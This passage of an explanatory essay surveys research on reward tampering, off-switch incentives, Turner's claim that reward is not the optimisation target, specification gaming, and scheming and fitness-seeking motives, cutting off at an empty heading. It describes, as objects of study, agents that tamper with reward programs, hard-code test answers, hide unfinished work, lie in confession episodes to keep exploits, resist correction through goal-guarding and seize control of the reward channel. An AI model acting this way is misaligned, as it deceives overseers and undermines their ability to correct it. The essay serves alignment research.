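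Uncertainty about the goal also gives the robot a reason to let people stop it, which the same group analysed in *The Off-Switch Game*. Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the robot lets the person decide, and the person never makes a mistake, the action goes ahead only when it is worth +10, so the average is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore has no reason to disable its off switch while it remains this uncertain.

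### Which designs remove the incentive to tamper

These proposals change what the agent maximises. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) provides a way to check whether such a change removes the incentive to tamper. It uses a *causal influence diagram*, in which points represent decisions, facts about the world and rewards, and arrows show which of them affect which others. An agent can have an incentive to influence a fact only if a path of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that fact, to a reward it maximises. Even if there is such a path, the agent may have no incentive.

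An ordinary reinforcement learning agent's actions can change the program that computes its reward, and thereby affect its later rewards. This may give the agent an incentive to tamper with the program.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a grid where an agent pushes diamonds and rocks into a goal area. The designer wants only diamonds, but the reward program initially rewards rocks by mistake. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the program. Switches on other squares let the agent change the program. The table shows what the best policy does under each design.

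| Design | What the agent maximises | Behaviour in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Reward from whatever program is in place at each step | Sets the program to reward both objects and collects both |
| Current reward function, allowing for later changes | The present program's score, knowing that a changed program would change its later actions | Avoids the user and the switches, and collects rocks |
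| Current reward function, ignoring later changes | The present program's score, as if that program would control all later actions | Takes the ordinary route past the user and collects diamonds |
| Direct learning | The intended reward, inferred from what the user does | Goes to the user first, then collects diamonds |
| Counterfactual reward | The score from the program that would exist if the agent had followed a fixed safe policy | Predicts that the user would have chosen diamonds and collects them |

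With one diamond and two rocks, the ordinary agent ends with a recorded reward of 3. The intended reward, +1 for each diamond and −1 for each rock, would total −1.

An agent that judges plans by its current reward function loses the original incentive to change its reward program, because doing so no longer changes the score it gives its plans. But tomorrow's program will affect what the agent does tomorrow, and the agent cares about that today. An agent that takes this into account has a reason to protect its current program, even from the designer, while one that ignores it has no reason to change the program or to resist a correction. A designer who worries about accidental damage to the program might prefer the agent that protects it, and one who expects to make corrections would prefer the agent that doesn't.

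The guarantee for the second kind requires that the reward program affect the world only through the agent's actions, and that the program's score depend only on the state of the world. Everitt and colleagues point out that the first condition can fail. For example, an agent might change its reward program to convince others that it will cooperate.

Direct learning includes Dewey's value learner and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In this approach, the agent can't change the intended reward, so its only reason to influence the user's data is to make the data more informative. This condition also depends on the agent's model of the data. The robot that accepted the answer to its leading question would violate it.

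Protecting the reward program does not protect its inputs. In another version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds over its camera lens, and the reward program, working exactly as written, counts the fake diamonds. An agent that judges plans by its current reward function would therefore still tape up the pictures. In the game example, it would still alter the record if its current function rewarded recorded wins.

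One solution is to compute reward from what the agent believes about the world, not from the latest camera image. An agent that remembers taping up a picture knows that the number of real diamonds has not changed. Bill Hibbard, who proposed this approach, acknowledges in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that it needs an accurate model of the world. He replies that an agent with an inaccurate model would fail in simpler ways anyway, just as a person who mistook a pistol for a hair dryer might shoot himself. The reward program must also read the agent's beliefs correctly. If it reads them incorrectly, the agent may score highly by forming beliefs that the program wrongly counts as success.

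These results show which incentives a design creates, but not whether training would produce an agent that follows the design. Everitt and colleagues also leave open how to specify a good reward, so an agent that never tampers can still pursue a badly chosen goal.

### When the agent's model of people is wrong

An agent that treats reward as evidence needs a rule for interpreting that evidence. The agent never observes the intended reward, so it cannot learn the rule by comparing people's behaviour with their real goals. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the designer has to supply the rule.

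A common rule is that people choose better options more often, with probability proportional to e^(value). Suppose someone who is trying to give up smoking still buys cigarettes on 8 days out of 10. Under this rule, those 4 to 1 odds mean that the person values buying ln 4, or about 1.39, more than not buying. A helpful robot using this rule would therefore buy the cigarettes, and another thousand days of the same behavior would only make it more confident. The rule also fails for data the agent has tampered with, since a corrupted message need not look like the choice of a person pursuing a goal.

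Counterfactual reward avoids this problem. The agent only has to predict how the user would have set the reward program under the safe policy, not infer what the user wants, and it can learn to do this from experience if the user's behaviour is stable. But it may ignore a real correction if the user wouldn't have made it under the safe policy.

Cohen objects that inferring goals from behaviour reintroduces the original ambiguity. A person might be acting for ordinary human purposes, or to put recordings of human actions into the machine that is watching. An agent that adopted the second explanation would try to control the recordings. Cohen acknowledges that an agent might find this explanation less plausible than the corresponding one about reward. It seems far-fetched for most of what people do, but less so when someone is deliberately demonstrating a task.

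Uncertainty also stops protecting people once the robot is confident enough. In the off-switch example, suppose the person makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, and let p be the robot's probability that the action is good. Acting at once is worth 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10. Letting the person decide is worth 9p − (1 − p) = 10p − 1. The robot does better to act without asking when p is above 0.9, because it is then more confident in its own judgement than in the person's.

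Defenders can reply that a robot should sometimes overrule a mistaken person, and that a robot with a correct model would do so only when overruling was better on average. But a robot that has misunderstood people can become just as confident. If the true goal is missing from its prior, it cannot learn that goal from any amount of evidence, and it may dismiss objections as the person's mistakes.

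Everitt and colleagues suggest combining two of their designs to deal with this. The agent would learn the intended reward, but when planning it would ignore the effects of any change to its learning process. If it drew bad conclusions, people could replace the learning process with a fixed reward function, and the agent would have no incentive to stop them. Its deference would then not depend on its uncertainty, although people would still have to notice the problem in time.

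Wanting more information can also be dangerous. An agent that only seeks better evidence about a person's wishes might interrogate that person by force. The person's dislike of interrogation gives the agent a reason not to, but again only if the agent correctly infers that this dislike is part of the goal.

### Making it work at scale

Training language models on human feedback uses part of this approach. Designers train a reward model on people's comparisons, treating them as evidence of what people prefer. But they then usually train the language model to maximise the reward model's score, as if that score were the goal itself. This step leaves out the uncertainty that made the lava robot cautious, unless designers add it back.

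An agent that stays uncertain about its goal needs a lot of computation, because it has to consider many possible goals and plan how its actions will affect what it learns about them. When a person like the one making paperclips and staples teaches it by example, it has to do even more reasoning. For years, researchers therefore studied these *assistance games* mostly in very small settings.

Laidlaw and colleagues' *AssistanceZero* (2025) is a much larger implementation. Its assistant helps a person build a house in Minecraft without being told what the house should look like, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The method extends AlphaZero's combination of a neural network and search. The network predicts the person's next actions and the unknown reward, and the search uses these predictions to choose which blocks to place or remove. The assistant outperformed others trained by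 imitation or by reinforcement learning without search. In a study with human players, it reduced the number of actions they needed to finish their buildings.

This is good evidence that an agent can plan usefully while uncertain about a person's goal, even when it cannot list every possible goal. But the goal was always an arrangement of blocks, and the experiment tested only how well the assistant helped. It did not test whether the assistant would tamper with evidence about the goal if it could.

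## The view that reward shapes a policy without becoming its goal

Cohen's argument about tampering starts from an agent that plans to maximise reward. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher who writes online as TurnTrout, doubts that training normally produces such an agent. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argues that reward changes what a network does without becoming the network's goal.

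### A definition and three claims

Turner calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it gets a lot of reward and also reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. Suppose a person trains a cleaning robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in the bin. If the robot earns many presses, it is a reward optimiser if it would also reliably choose a press with the rubbish left on the floor over a clear floor with no press. Because the definition is about choices, a robot could meet it without representing reward anywhere in its network. High reward alone does not show that a robot is a reward optimiser, because a robot that would choose the clear floor and one that would choose the press behave alike as long as clearing rubbish is the only way to get a press.

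Turner makes three claims:

1. Reward is not an agent's goal by definition.
2. In realistic settings, reward functions do not represent goals.
3. Reinforcement learning will not produce agents that chiefly value the reward signal.

The first claim follows from the policy gradient formula, in which reward multiplies the gradient of an action's log-probability. The formula doesn't require the policy to predict or pursue reward. Others had made the point earlier. Evan Hubinger replied that *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), which he co-wrote, had already explained that nobody knows how to train an agent to pursue a specified reward. Turner answered that researchers often accept this when asked but then reason as if it were false.

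The second claim is harder to accept as it stands. In chess, P(win) − P(loss) ranks outcomes just as the designer does, so it represents her goal well. Turner argues that the network receives updates rather than this ranking. Two rewards that express the same preference can produce different updates, as the scores of 2 and 1 and of 1 and 0 did in the earlier comparison. Turner therefore prefers to treat reward as a schedule for strengthening behaviour. A reward function can still state the designer's goal, but this does not give the agent the same goal.

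Most of the dispute is about the third claim, which is a prediction about trained agents. In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to *model-free* policy gradients, which improve a policy without using a model of the environment to plan. Examples include REINFORCE and PPO, a widely used refinement of REINFORCE.

### What an update strengthens

Turner's main example is a person eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" and "raise the slice to my mouth". If the person had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the reward would have strengthened that thought too, and the person would have come to care more about reward. But reward does not automatically create such thoughts.

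*Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022) describes the same mechanism from the model's point of view, using an imagined person who wakes with no memories, acts for a while, falls unconscious and wakes again with a slightly altered mind. The changes make some actions more likely, but the person never receives anything.

A small calculation shows when this process would favour thoughts about reward. Suppose a language model starts each attempt by choosing one of two plans, "do the task" or "get the reward", and chooses the second with probability q. Success earns 1 and failure 0. If one parameter controls the choice, as in the earlier example of two moves, REINFORCE changes that parameter on average by

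q(1 − q) × (success rate of "get the reward" − success rate of "do the task")

| q | Success with "do the task" | Success with "get the reward" | Average update towards "get the reward" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 90% | 0 |
| 1% | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 1% | 80% | 90% | 0.00099 |
| 50% | 80% | 90% | 0.025 |

If the model never thinks about reward, training has no such thoughts to strengthen. If it sometimes does, but both plans work equally well, training favours neither. Only when aiming at reward works better, perhaps because the grader has a flaw, does training push towards it. (Whether that happens often enough to make reward the main goal is the subject of the next section.)

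Turner relied on the first case in 2022. He asked why a robot early in training would think about reward any more than about the blue walls of the room it was cleaning. But in a real network, behaviours share parameters, so an update can also build something new. For this reason, Turner corrected the essay in November 2022, replacing the claim that reward reinforces the computations that came before it with the claim that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation.

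The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised the related objection that a network might learn to think about reward, just as language models learned to use the meanings of words without starting from thoughts about meaning. Turner replied that training builds the features an agent needs to choose its actions. A network in a maze has to tell walls from exits, but it doesn't need to represent where the computer stores its reward. This is a good answer as long as the task and the reward agree, but where they differ, information about the grader helps the agent choose the action that scores best.

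### Unexplored rewards and settled goals

Some algorithms provably reach the policy with the highest return, which seems to contradict Turner. For example, *value iteration* keeps a table of estimates of the future reward from each state and repeatedly updates each estimate using those of neighbouring states. A large reward far away eventually raises the estimates everywhere.

Turner points out that an algorithm like this could turn anyone into a drug addict. Suppose ordinary life earns 1 per step, which is worth 100 in total at a discount factor of 0.99, and a drug 100 steps away gives a single reward of 1,000. The drug is worth 1,000 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 366, now, so the optimal policy is to set off at once. But people who never try the drug never learn from its reward. The proofs assume that the algorithm takes every state into account, and a real agent that tried everything would soon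 destroy itself. Byrnes gives the example of an agent that has to drop an anvil on its own head to find out what happens. He broadly agrees with Turner but would soften the thesis to say that an agent won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward.

Turner also argues that a capable agent would avoid becoming a reward optimiser. A robot that already cares about clearing rubbish could foresee that pressing its own button would make it more likely to press the button again, and that it would later leave the rubbish where it was. That would be bad by its present goal, so it would avoid pressing the button. In Everitt and colleagues' grid, the agent that protected its current reward program reasoned in the same way.

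Jacob Cannell, another reader, replied that an agent able to predict its own updates could also predict the reward, and would seek it. Who is right depends on whether the agent judges its plans by a goal it has already learned, as Turner's robot does, or by predicted reward, as Cannell's agent does. Turner's argument therefore explains how an agent with a goal other than reward would keep that goal, but not why training would give it that goal in the first place.

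Turner does expect intelligent agents to care about reward to some extent, as people do. He guesses that most people, unless very hungry, would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than eat the pizza without the pleasure. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised the concern that if agents come to value reward strongly as a means to other things, they might plausibly come to value it for its own sake, unless the two kinds of value arise in very different ways.

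### Systems that search for reward

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on machine learning, objects that Turner's argument leaves out systems that plan, such as AlphaZero. AlphaZero's search uses a network to estimate results, and Gwern regards this network as a shortcut. The longer the search runs, the more real endings of the game it reaches and the less the network's errors matter, until the program chooses whichever move has the highest expected result. Such a program will give up pieces to make a win safer, because a larger margin of victory earns no extra reward.

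Turner concedes that AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable explanation of its observations and plans for the highest expected reward, would pursue reward. He thinks the key question is probably how much of a system's computation is search done when choosing an action. But he does not count AlphaZero as a reward optimiser, because its search depends on a network that may have learned to value things that merely accompanied winning.

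A change in the scoring would separate these possibilities. Suppose that after training, the designer reversed the results so that the player who was checkmated got +1. A program that searched every line to the end would immediately try to get checkmated. AlphaZero, whose search usually stops much earlier, would probably keep playing normally, because its network would still rate the old winning positions highly. The new scores would guide its moves only near the end of the game, when its search reached enough real endings.

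Gwern is right that AlphaZero plans towards what its reward measures, and that it does so more when it searches more. But Turner's definition depends on whether an agent would take the reward without doing the task, and no move in a simulated board game gives AlphaZero that choice. The disagreement about AlphaZero is partly about whether "reward" means winning or the number that records a win.

Gwern's second argument applies even to the model-free methods to which Turner limited his essay. Suppose the left of two levers gives a reward and the right one doesn't. REINFORCE can train a simple network without inputs to pull the left lever, but if the levers are swapped after training ends, the network will keep pulling the left one. Now suppose the network has a memory, receives its past rewards as input and trains in a world where the levers sometimes swap. After training, it will still switch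 levers after a few failures, even though its parameters no longer change.

The network has learned something close to statistical inference. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and past results make the odds 999 to 1 that the left lever is good. Each failure of the left lever is four times as likely if the levers have swapped. After four failures, the odds still favour the left lever, 999 to 256. After a fifth, they favour the right one, 1,024 to 999.

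REINFORCE does no planning, yet here it produces a policy that uses past rewards to find future ones. This is a strong objection to inferring that a policy is simple because its training algorithm is simple. The result doesn't show that every policy seeks reward, since the first network did not. It also requires that the agent can observe its rewards. A language model usually doesn't receive its score during an attempt, but a coding agent that can run the tests gets very similar information.

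Wei Dai, a computer scientist, suggested how a more general agent might come to pursue reward. If reward is among its inputs, a curious agent might notice that the number depends on its behaviour and wonder whether to try to increase it. Training could then strengthen a decision to try. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner helped to shape the essay, replied that the training algorithm cannot look ahead, so the agent would first have to try the idea and earn reward from it. Whether the agent takes that first step is then a matter of chance, but if it does, the rest of Dai's account follows from the mechanism Turner himself describes.

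### Researchers who select for reward

Daniel Filan, an alignment researcher, defended the textbook statement that an agent's job is to maximise reward. He pointed out that if a training algorithm did not produce high-reward policies, researchers would look for another that did. Reward would then be the target of the research process even if no single algorithm made it the target of the agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler likewise described developers as choosing among competing training systems, while distinguishing the roles of developers, training systems and agents.

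This objection explains why reinforcement learning usually yields policies that score well, but it gives little evidence about what those policies pursue. Researchers compare methods mainly on tasks where they expect a high score to mean good work. They also consider how much computing a method needs and how well it works on new tasks, and they try to fix a method if its agents score well in ways they dislike, as the boat in CoastRunners did. Their choices therefore favour agents that do well when reward and task agree, and don't show which one an agent would choose if the two conflicted. Competition between methods could still weaken Turner's case indirectly. If planning systems earned more reward, researchers would adopt them, and his essay would apply to fewer agents.

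### Two meanings of reward hacking

By 2025, language models were often cheating on coding tasks, and many people took this as proof that Turner had been wrong. He replied that December in *2025-Era “Reward Hacking” Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*. He argues that the term "reward hacking" covers two kinds of behaviour. In *reward optimisation*, an AI tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by rewriting the reward function to return the largest possible number. In *specification gaming*, it finds an unintended way to produce work that scores well, such as writing the expected answer to each test into the program. Turner says his 2022 essay was about reward optimisation, and that nearly everything researchers had observed was specification gaming.

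*Confusion around the term reward hacking* (2026) discusses a different definition, on which a model hacks its reward if it does something undesired that scores well under the reward function used to train it. Applying this definition requires knowing how the model was trained and what the designer wanted, but not what the model was trying to do, so the boat that circled for targets counts as reward hacking whatever its goal was.

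The dispute is also about motives. Commenting on an OpenAI study of cheating by reasoning models, Turner wrote that the AI was optimising for something like passing the tests. In ordinary training, the tests decide the reward, so an agent that wants to pass them and one that wants reward would cheat in the same way. The two agents would behave differently in two other situations, if they understood those situations.

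| What the agent wants | The tests run, but nothing records the result | The agent can raise its recorded reward without passing |
|---|---|---|
| A working program | Writes the program | Writes the program |
| To pass the tests | Writes in the expected answers | Writes in the expected answers |
| Reward | Has no reason to do either | Raises the recorded reward |

A model's written reasoning is less informative. A model that writes about getting a higher reward may value reward for its own sake, but Turner lists three other explanations. It may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating what it has read about AI systems, or pursuing reward as a means to something else.

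Some cases are hard to classify even when the behaviour is clear. A reader of the 2025 essay mentioned an AI that was told to make a function run as fast as possible and overwrote the timer to report zero. This looks like tampering with the reward if the timer is part of the reward function, but like specification gaming if the timer only supplies its input. Another reader preferred the second description, comparing the timer to a camera. Turner's distinction between the two requires a boundary somewhere on the path from the world to the recorded number.

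Several readers doubted that the boundary matters much in practice. One thought that OpenAI's o3 model really aims to "solve the task", but that its idea of the task is closer to what earns reward than to what people intend. This reader didn't expect o3 to overwrite its own reward, but expected a stronger version of the same tendency to be dangerous for similar reasons. Another pointed out that a deployed model usually has no reward signal to overwrite, though a model that kept learning during use would have one.

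The distinction affects what designers should protect. They would have to secure the stored number and the program that produces it if an agent's goal were the signal itself, whereas better tests would help more if its goal were only to pass them. Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed *Reward is not the optimization target*, later clarified that he considers various forms of reward-seeking very likely and compatible with the essay. His example was Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cheating on unit tests, which Turner would call specification gaming.

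### What Turner changed his mind about

Turner's 2025 essay withdraws one of his original arguments. He had reasoned that reward could become an agent's main goal only if the agent started to seek it early in training, when it would not yet know what reward is. People, for example, come to value their friends long before they learn about the brain's reward system. But language models read about reward during pretraining, before reinforcement learning begins. In the calculation above, pretraining raises q from zero to a positive number, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward if they improve the score.

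Turner had warned in 2022 that he had not analysed pretrained models. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did then, for three reasons:

- Models may learn from human writing that clever AI systems always pursue reward, come to see themselves as clever AI systems and act accordingly.
- He thinks it would be easy to make a language model prioritise reward on purpose, either by telling it to or by training it to.
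- Since models already have the concept of reward, training can strengthen computations that seek it.

Only the third reason reverses part of Turner's original argument. The first adds a cause outside reinforcement learning, and the second shows that a reward optimiser is possible but not that one would appear by accident. Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce one spontaneously. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model almost never altered its own reward function, and he has published conditions under which he would admit he was wrong.

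### The fears behind the essay

Turner wrote the 2022 essay against predictions of disaster that, in his view, treated reward maximisation as part of the definition of reinforcement learning. He names Eliezer Yudkowsky's *List of Lethalities* as an example. He later challenged the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, who had made a similar argument in a talk and cited Cohen's paper on tampering. Turner's first claim is enough to answer the argument from definition, and nothing in his later essay weakens it.

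Cohen's argument does not depend on that definition, because it starts from an agent that already plans for reward. Turner can deny that policy gradients usually produce such an agent, but Gwern's lever example shows that they can produce policies that infer where reward is. Since language models already know about reward, Turner can no longer argue that they would learn about it too late for it to become their goal. Turner's case then rests on a prediction about which goals training strengthens most.

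An agent could also seize the reward channel without valuing reward. Pope remarked that the cleaning robot would probably want control of its button so that nobody could change its goals. He called this power-seeking rather than reward-seeking, but the people trying to correct the robot would face much the same problem. Turner's argument that agents protect their existing goals therefore makes them less likely to take control for the sake of reward, but gives them another reason to take it.

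Specification gaming can also cause serious harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking an evaluation, so they may have wanted a passing score rather than a training reward, but the attack was just as harmful either way.

In his 2022 essay, Turner advises researchers to stop looking for objectives that are safe to maximise and to ask instead how training can develop good reasoning in an agent. This advice has a limit, because mistakes in the reward function still determine which behaviour training strengthens, even if no agent ever maximises that function. Ngo gave the example that if people reward agents for lying to them, they will tend to get less honest agents. Turner agreed, so on his own account an accurate grader still matters, because the rewards it gives shape whatever goals the agent acquires.

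## The view that training favours policies that pursue reward

If people reward an agent for lying, as in Ngo's example, the agent might learn to tell certain lies, or it might learn to do whatever scores well. Some researchers consider the second more likely, because a habit of telling certain lies exploits only one mistake in the grader, while an agent that aims to score well can exploit all of them. They accept Turner's point that reward isn't by definition an agent's goal, but argue that training keeps whatever scores well, and that pursuing a high score is a good way to get one.

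### The argument from grader mistakes

Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, imagines a company that trains one very capable model on many kinds of task, with people rating much of its work. The model comes to understand that it is in training, how training works and what its raters get wrong, which Cotra calls *situational awareness*. Where the raters hold a false belief, the model gets more reward by agreeing with them than by telling the truth. For example, if the Catholic Church had trained it in the 1400s, it would have scored better by hiding any evidence that the Earth goes round the Sun.

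Cotra calls this strategy *playing the training game*. It requires the agent to understand its situation, so the boat that drove in circles in CoastRunners does not count. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) excludes such cases from reward-seeking for the same reason.

An honest model gets as much reward as one that plays the game when the raters are right, and less when they are wrong. Honesty can therefore match playing the game overall only if training contains no situation in which the model could see that dishonesty would get more reward. More careful raters make fewer mistakes, but the model can still exploit the ones they make. If the company punishes the bad behaviour it finds, the model may learn to avoid only what people can find.

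The argument doesn't show that the model wants reward. A model that wanted to help people, or to make paperclips, could also play the training game if it expected this to serve its aim later. Cotra argues that a powerful enough model would eventually try to seize control from people if it wanted reward, and also if it had most other motives. The main exception she sees is a model that genuinely wants to help and empower people, which she thinks is possible but doesn't expect by default. Her argument depends on the assumption that companies race to build the most powerful models they can and take only basic precautions.

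Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, separates the motives that could lie behind the same good score. Suppose training rewards an agent for collecting gold coins. The agent might want:

- gold coins, which is the goal that the reward specifies
- anything made of gold, if coins were the only gold objects in training
- reward in the current episode
- power after training, with reward as a means of getting it

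Carlsmith calls an agent with the last motive a *schemer*. He agrees with Turner that the structure of training doesn't settle which motive an agent acquires, but he gives two reasons to take the pursuit of reward seriously. First, an agent that understands its training will score well if it wants reward. Second, developers can find and penalise many rival motives. For instance, they can put a curious agent where exploring brings no reward. If it explores anyway, it gets less reward, and training weakens its curiosity. The same method can't weaken the pursuit of reward, because an agent that wants reward does whatever the test rewards.

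### The behavioural selection model

In 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research proposed the *behavioural selection model*, a general way to compare motives. Mallen summarises it in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026). The model treats motives as competitors, and a motive is *fit* if it gains a lot of influence over what the AI does in deployment, when people put the AI to work.

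The analysis starts with a causal graph that runs from an agent's actions to this influence and beyond. For a coding agent whose reward is its test score plus a rating from a reward model, a simple version is

code and report → tests and rating → reward → reinforcement → influence in deployment → later consequences

The next step is to place each motive at the point on the graph that an agent with that motive aims for, and then ask whether the agent would take the actions that lead to its selection.

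Suppose the tests and the reward model each give up to 1 point. On 80% of tasks, good work earns both points. On 10%, faulty tests reject every correct program, so an agent can pass only by hard-coding the expected answers. On the other 10%, the agent can't finish a part of the job that the tests don't cover, and the reward model gives 1 point to a report that hides this and 0.5 to one that admits it.

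| What the agent wants or does | Ordinary tasks | Faulty tests | Unfinished work | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to give the user working code and an honest report | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.85 |
| Wants to pass the tests, and reports honestly | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.95 |
| Wants reward | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 |
| Wants power later, and seeks reward to get it | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 |
| Writes good code, copies answers when tests are faulty and hides unfinished work, all from habit | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 |

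The last three rows correspond to the three main families of highly fit motives in Mallen's account. *Fitness-seekers* aim at being selected or at something just before it on the graph, such as reward. Schemers aim at a later consequence of being selected. A *kludge* is a bundle of motives that lie further back on the graph but together produce equally fit behaviour. All three earn the maximum reward, so the training data can't separate them.

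The honest agent's disadvantage depends on how often the grader is wrong. In the growth model used earlier for the rare exploit, suppose an agent pursues reward in 1 attempt in 1,000 and is honest in the others. If the average rewards differ by 0.15, the two strategies become equally common after about 46 units of training. If both kinds of mistake were ten times rarer, the difference would be 0.015 and this would take about 460 units. Selection therefore still favours pursuing reward unless the grader is perfect, but a better grader can weaken selection so much that other influences on training matter more.

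### Priors that could break the tie

The model needs *priors* to predict which of the equally fit families training will produce. Priors are features of networks and training algorithms that make some motives easier to reach than others with the same score.

Training may favour reward-seekers and schemers partly because they are simpler. Each has a single aim that applies to every task, while a kludge needs a separate habit for each kind of flaw. Mallen suggests that training may favour a general aim because it reinforces a widely useful pattern of thought in more situations.

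Training may also favour reward-seekers over schemers because reward-seekers need less reasoning. A schemer has to work out that earning reward now will serve its long-term aim, and keep checking whether that is still true. If it is always true during training, the checks never improve the score, so training might gradually remove the circuits that perform them. The agent would then pursue reward for its own sake.

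A great many long-term aims would give a schemer a reason to seek reward now, and training could settle on the simplest of them. Carlsmith guesses that the extra reasoning a schemer must do outweighs this advantage. Any capable model already needs detailed concepts of reward, honesty and human values, so a simpler goal saves only the small amount of machinery that connects one of these concepts to the model's choices. His gut estimate is still a roughly 25% chance of substantial scheming if developers use standard methods to train a somewhat better than human-level model that has coherent goals and understands its situation. Nobody has measured the size of either effect in a real network.

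The kind of policy that training produces affects what an agent does when circumstances change. Suppose a company replaces its reward model with one that penalises overconfident reports, and tells the agent. A reward-seeker would start to admit unfinished work immediately, while an agent acting from habit might go on hiding it until further training changed the habit. A schemer would admit it only while it thought a high score would help it gain power.

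### Reward and its neighbours

Reward isn't the only simple aim close to selection on the causal graph. Mallen therefore argues that anyone who finds reward-seekers plausible should find other fitness-seekers plausible too. He describes three idealised types:

- A *reward-on-the-episode seeker* wants a high reward in the current episode.
- A *return-on-the-action seeker* wants strong reinforcement for its present action alone, and so cares about the discounted rewards that follow it.
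- A *deployment-influence seeker* wants to be the AI that people put to work, even if this means giving up reward.

When a language model receives one undiscounted reward at the end of an episode, every action in that episode has the same return, so the first two types behave identically in ordinary training. They can behave differently when designers reward steps separately.

When an algorithm limits its updates, the action with the highest expected return can differ from the one that is reinforced most. Suppose the algorithm ignores any part of an action's advantage above 2, and an agent can choose between a certain advantage of 2 and a 30% chance of 10, with 0 otherwise. The gamble is worth 3 on average, but its average reinforcement is only 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, compared with 2 for the certain option. An agent that pursued return would gamble, so training would favour one that aimed directly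 at being reinforced and took the certain option.

These differences matter when developers try to detect a bad motive. In an *honest test*, they give an agent real control over its own training inside a sealed system and tell it truthfully what will happen. A reward-on-the-episode seeker that believes them sets its reward to the maximum, even though it knows the developers may then scrap it, while a deployment-influence seeker behaves well so that they will keep it.

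Mallen concludes that removing every agent that fails such tests could leave agents that are harder to detect. Developers who keep finding bad motives can deploy the model anyway, train it until the warning signs disappear, or fall behind their competitors. Training directly on the test could also just teach a reward-seeker to disbelieve the offer.

### Reward in this episode or beyond it

An agent that wants reward might care only about the current episode, or also about its later episodes and those of other copies of the same model. Carlsmith calls only the first kind a *reward-on-the-episode seeker*. If an agent plays the training game to gain power over its future rewards, he calls it a schemer.

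Carlsmith defines an episode as the period over which training pushes the agent to consider consequences, which may differ from what designers call an episode. If a takeover would need at least six months and the episode lasts a week, an agent that cares only about the episode gains nothing by preparing for a takeover. It might even report other AIs that were preparing, if reporting earned reward. An agent that cares about later rewards has a reason to join them and hide its intentions.

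Some training methods create conflicts between seeking reward in the current episode and seeking it across all episodes. Suppose that after each task, developers ask an agent in a separate episode whether it cheated, and give it a reward of 1 for an honest answer and 0 for a lie. The agent has found a flaw worth an extra 0.5 on each of the next 100 tasks, and the developers will repair the flaw if they learn about it. An agent that wants reward only in the current episode confesses, because that earns it 1. An agent that values reward in all episodes equally lies, giving up 1 to keep 50.

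Training reinforces confession here because each lie lowers the reward of the episode in which the agent tells it. This could make the agent care only about the current episode. It could also teach an agent that cares about what happens beyond the episode to confess now so that training doesn't change what it cares about, a strategy called *goal-guarding*. Both agents would give the same answers.

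If episodes never affect one another, the conflict doesn't arise, and training puts no direct pressure on how far ahead the agent looks. That could then depend on the agent's initial idea of itself. Human writing often treats all copies of a named AI as one character, which may lead a model to care about every copy's reward. But the two aims use mostly the same mechanisms, so a small change in whose reward counts might turn one into the other.

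An agent that cares only about reward in the current episode is also less reassuring if the episode is long. If it treated its whole deployment as one episode, it could have time to seize control of the reward process. Carlsmith adds that an agent might want the number recorded for this episode never to change, which would give it a reason to guard the record indefinitely.

### One general motive or many habits

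The main objection to this view is that training favours a general motive, such as the desire for reward, only if it is easier to learn than the habits it replaces. An agent that wants reward still has to learn what each grader accepts. If learning that a grader accepts copied answers is as hard as learning to copy the answers, adding a desire for reward makes the policy more complicated.

Suppose each habit adds 3 units of complexity and a general desire for reward adds 10. The remaining complexity depends on how easily the agent can work out what a grader accepts.

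| Number of flawed graders | Separate habits | General motive, if each grader costs 3 units to work out | General motive, if each costs 1 unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 16 | 12 |
| 20 | 60 | 70 | 30 |

The general motive is simpler only when there are many different flaws and the agent can work them out with little computation. Defenders can reply that capable language models meet both conditions, since they train on a wide range of tasks and can often read the tests or reason about what a rater will like. They have also learned about reward before reinforcement learning begins, as Turner now accepts. And they don't have to reason about reward at every step, because an agent can store the results as ready-made responses, as Mallen points out.

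Prior knowledge also supports the opposing view, because pretraining teaches a model what users usually want. Doing what the user wants, with a few learned exceptions, may therefore be a simpler policy than pursuing reward. Such a kludge can score just as well if the exceptions cover the grader's mistakes. Mallen himself considers it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* suggests that current models pursue something like the appearance of success across many kinds of task, but that a large part of this behaviour, perhaps most, comes from a kludge of motives. The essay calls this speculative. If this is right, whether models have a general motive or many habits is a matter of degree.

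### Giving bad rewards a harmless motive to reinforce

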